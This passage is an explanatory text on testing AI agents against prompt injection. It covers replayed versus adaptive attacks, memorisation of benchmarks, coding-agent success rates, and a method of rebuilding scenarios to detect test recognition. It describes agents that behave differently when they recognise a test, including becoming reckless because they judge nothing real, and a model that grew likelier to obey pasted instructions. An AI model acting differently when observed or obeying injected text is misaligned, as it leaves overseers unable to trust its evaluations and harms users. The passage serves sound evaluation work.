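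Damianakis and Psounis report that Anthropic and Google both replay a fixed set of attacks from the public competition, which ensures that the agent is exposed to attacks but not that the attacks are strong. Anthropic's card warns that fixed sets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security", and the company also runs adaptive tests. The card also reports that, during training, early versions that had learned to spot injections in tool results became more likely to obey instructions in text that the user had pasted, so a test limited to tool results would have recorded only the improvement.

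### When the agent recognises the test

An agent may also behave differently because it recognises the test. It might become more careful, for example after seeing an odd marker string, or it might decide that nothing is real and do harm it would otherwise avoid.

In the competition, attacks on coding agents succeeded in 2.5% of attempts, compared with 4.8% for agents using other tools. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding conversations, which came from real coding tools, may resemble material the models saw in safety training. If so, the lower rate partly reflects the models' familiarity with such material. The evidence is weak, because the scenarios and the effort participants put into them also differed.

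Public benchmarks and replayed attacks carry a particular risk that the model has already seen them. To support robustness research, the organisers gave each developer the competition attacks on its own models. If a developer trained on those attacks and later replayed them, the test would partly measure memorisation.

To check whether an agent resists attacks because it recognises the scenario, a tester can build a second version of each scenario with new names, addresses, page layouts and payload wording but the same user task and attacker's goal. If the attack success rate (ASR) rises sharply in the new version while exposure and payload strength stay about the same, the agent's resistance in the old version depended on recognising it. If the ASR stays low, familiarity with the old details is a less likely explanation, but the agent could still have recognised that it was in a test, for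 instance because the inbox held much less email than a real office's would.
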